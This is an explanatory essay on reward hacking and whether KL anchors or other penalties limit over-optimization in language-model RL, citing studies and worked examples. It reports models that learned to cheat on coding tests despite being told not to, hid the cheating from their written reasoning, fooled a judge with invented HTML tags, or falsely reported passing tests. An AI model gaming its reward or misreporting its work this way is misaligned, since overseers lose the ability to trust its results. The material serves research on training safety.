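In practice, a developer trains on a score that only approximates the goal, and training can raise the score while the behavior gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimization when the score comes from a learned reward model. A common argument holds that an anchor limits the damage:

1. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants.
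2. The developer fitted or designed it on outputs like the reference model's.
3. It is less reliable on outputs unlike those.
4. Limiting drift therefore keeps the model where the score is reliable.

Hardly anyone disputes that scores are proxies for the goal. A reward model learns from limited data, and even a checking program can be wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that code may pass the available tests but fail on inputs the tests omit.

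### What the developer fitted the score on

With human feedback, the responses that people compare usually come from the initial model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people who write a reward by hand also have some typical behavior in mind. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. But RL produced a policy that parked self-driving cars on the highway on-ramps, which raised the average speed and left the cars behind them waiting.

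Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Such a score can still be very wrong about responses that the starting policy rarely gives. In the bomb-making example, suppose the refusal scored 2 contains dangerous details and deserves −1. Because the old model gives that refusal only 1% of the time, the score still has a correlation of 0.58 with the true value across the old model's responses.

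The reference model may also have the fault already. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 testbed for reward hacking, lets researchers study whether supervised fine-tuning introduces the hack before RL begins. If it does, the ideal anchored policy would preserve the hack under a pass-or-fail score. Li, Pandey and Chen note in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) that if a tenth of the reference model's accepted answers to a prompt are wrong, a tenth of the new model's will be too, at any β. The same holds for the ideal joint policy, since the two optima have the same form for pass-or-fail scores.

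Real training can differ from this in either direction. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny transformer on multiplication, without a KL penalty, using a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. About 13% of accepted answers were wrong before RL. This fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all the problems shared one, with large differences between runs. The verifier's error rate was the same in both cases. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the verifier accepts or rejects an answer on one problem, that answer also becomes more or less likely on the others.

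A reference can be unsafe even if it was trained on the behavior of trustworthy people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that imitates trusted people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because the training data doesn't rule it out. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero drift from it but infinite KL divergence from the people. For an idealized Bayesian imitator, the paper proves that after a simple unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with little drift. The bound on this drift doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly. Joint training has a similar weakness, because prediction loss on old text does little to constrain the model in situations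 that the text doesn't cover.

### How reliability changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a learned reward fails as a model drifts. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the "gold" score from the large model. Writing d for the square root of KL(new ‖ ref), they found that under RL the gold score changed by about

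d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks and then falls. By this formula, the entire gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the model could drift further before its gold score declined.

More preference data helped too, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

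σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more drift can't raise this ceiling, and it may lead to over-optimization. Ten times as much data raises the useful drift by at most 2.3. The formula also suggests why reward can keep growing with the square root of drift even when the drift is large, which the Bayesian account left unexplained.

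In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues optimized by choosing among sampled responses or reweighting them, so they didn't test what happens when RL changes a network's weights.

KL is also an imperfect measure of distance. Gao and colleagues found that RL reached a much larger KL than picking the best of n samples did, so a safe limit for one method may not suit another. On long tasks, small changes in each action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller that gives insulin to simulated patients, using a proxy reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses kept the controller close to the original policy at each step but moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions did not improve on the starting policy's true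 reward of −72,600. A KL penalty on the combinations of patient state and dose raised it to −48,900.

### Whether limiting drift helps

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At any given drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the score settle sooner, much like early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and their RL algorithm already limited the size of each policy update.

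In more recent experiments, the penalty matters more when the score is easy to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models against learned reward models, with early stopping in every arm. The KL penalty still raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%. They then trained models on school mathematics, using either a rule or a small judge model to score correctness. The table shows true accuracy in percent.

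| Score and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty stopped the larger model from doing this. With the rule, however, it hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. The gradient penalty did best in every case and didn't use a frozen copy. It favors policies whose score changes little when the weights change slightly, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could also lead a model to a broad peak that is wrong.

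A KL penalty can also fail to stop reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, told four open models about ways to cheat on coding tests and asked the models not to cheat. All four learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tried, including zero. In a follow-up, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the penalty made models more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

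*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. Moya and colleagues prove that a training record containing only the verifier's judgments can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so no regularizer based on it can guarantee fewer errors without also risking correct answers. The developer therefore needs some independent checks of correctness.

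### Rare responses with enormous scores

A small drift from the reference model can do a lot of damage if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than it is.

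If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL(new ‖ ref) of only 0.15. Errors above a million occur with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Producing those once in 100,000 responses raises the score just as much, and KL(new ‖ ref) falls to 0.0003. The prediction loss in joint training would penalize these policies even less, because KL(ref ‖ new) is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second.

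Errors with lighter tails are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues show that if these errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value indefinitely. The reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed, although they doubt that real errors are independent of the true value. They also note that RL may never find the extreme policies in their proof. A bounded score, such as pass or fail, rules out the problem with heavy tails but not ordinary reward hacking.

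Laidlaw and colleagues recommend another penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the reference's responses. It is 100,000 in the first heavy-tailed case and 100 million in the second, so it strongly discourages both. In their language-model experiment, the true reward was 16.37 before RL and 9.16 after RL without a penalty. With each penalty at its best strength, it was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

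### The same faulty score in both recipes

The bomb-making example shows how the effect of the chosen divergence depends on the kind of error. The anchored and joint policies are the ones from the second section. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the optimal policy under a chi-squared anchor instead multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows linearly with reward. At the same proxy reward of 0.83, the chi-squared policy gives the instructions 29% of the time, the curt refusal 58% and the refusal with help 13%. The table shows the average true value under different errors.

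| What the score gets wrong | Old model | KL anchor | Joint | Chi-squared anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Response scored 2 is worthless | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Response scored 1 is worthless | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Response scored 2 is harmful (−1) | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.26 | 0.45 |

The joint policy relies most on the rare response with the highest score, so it does badly if that score is wrong and well if the error is in the curt refusal's score. The result depends on the kind of error, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the two recipes. If reward models make most of their large errors on rare responses, that would count against the joint loss, but none of these experiments compares the recipes on that point.

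Joint training also exposes the model to a faulty classifier throughout pretraining. Without a frozen copy, the developer can't set a KL limit or go back to an earlier model after discovering the fault. However, the prediction loss stops the reward from eliminating good existing responses that the classifier scores too low.

The effect of classifier errors also depends on how training uses the classifier. In the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues tested in 2023, the classifier labels existing documents. The model can learn the classifier's mistakes, but training doesn't search for new text that scores highly. If the joint loss instead rewards the model's own outputs, that search starts during pretraining, and the model can exploit the classifier's errors as it can in later RL.

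### Goals that need a competent model first

Some goals can't be scored at the start of pretraining, however good the scorer. Suppose a developer wants a model to work on a program for several hours and then report honestly which tests still fail. The scorer has to compare the report with the work, but an untrained model produces neither, so every attempt gets the same score and RL has nothing to reinforce. A slightly better model might write "all tests pass" because such reports often end that way. The scorer couldn't easily tell whether the model was being dishonest or had misunderstood the test results.

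Rewarding success before a model can do the task can also teach it to cheat. UK AISI used coding problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time, so cheating was by far the easier way to earn the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games and found that most cheated more often as the tasks got harder. To reward honest work, a developer therefore has to choose tasks that the model can sometimes complete honestly.

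Examples added early in training don't have this limitation, because a model can read about honest reports long before it can write them. Golechha and colleagues show that documents can affect what RL later teaches, though they studied bad behavior. They trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the coding cheats, then on ordinary instructions. The documents alone hardly made the models more likely to cheat. But during RL, both Olmo models learned to use the cheats even though the prompts didn't mention them, while both GPT-OSS models did not. For honest work on long tasks, a developer could likewise put examples in pretraining and add the reward once the model can do the work.
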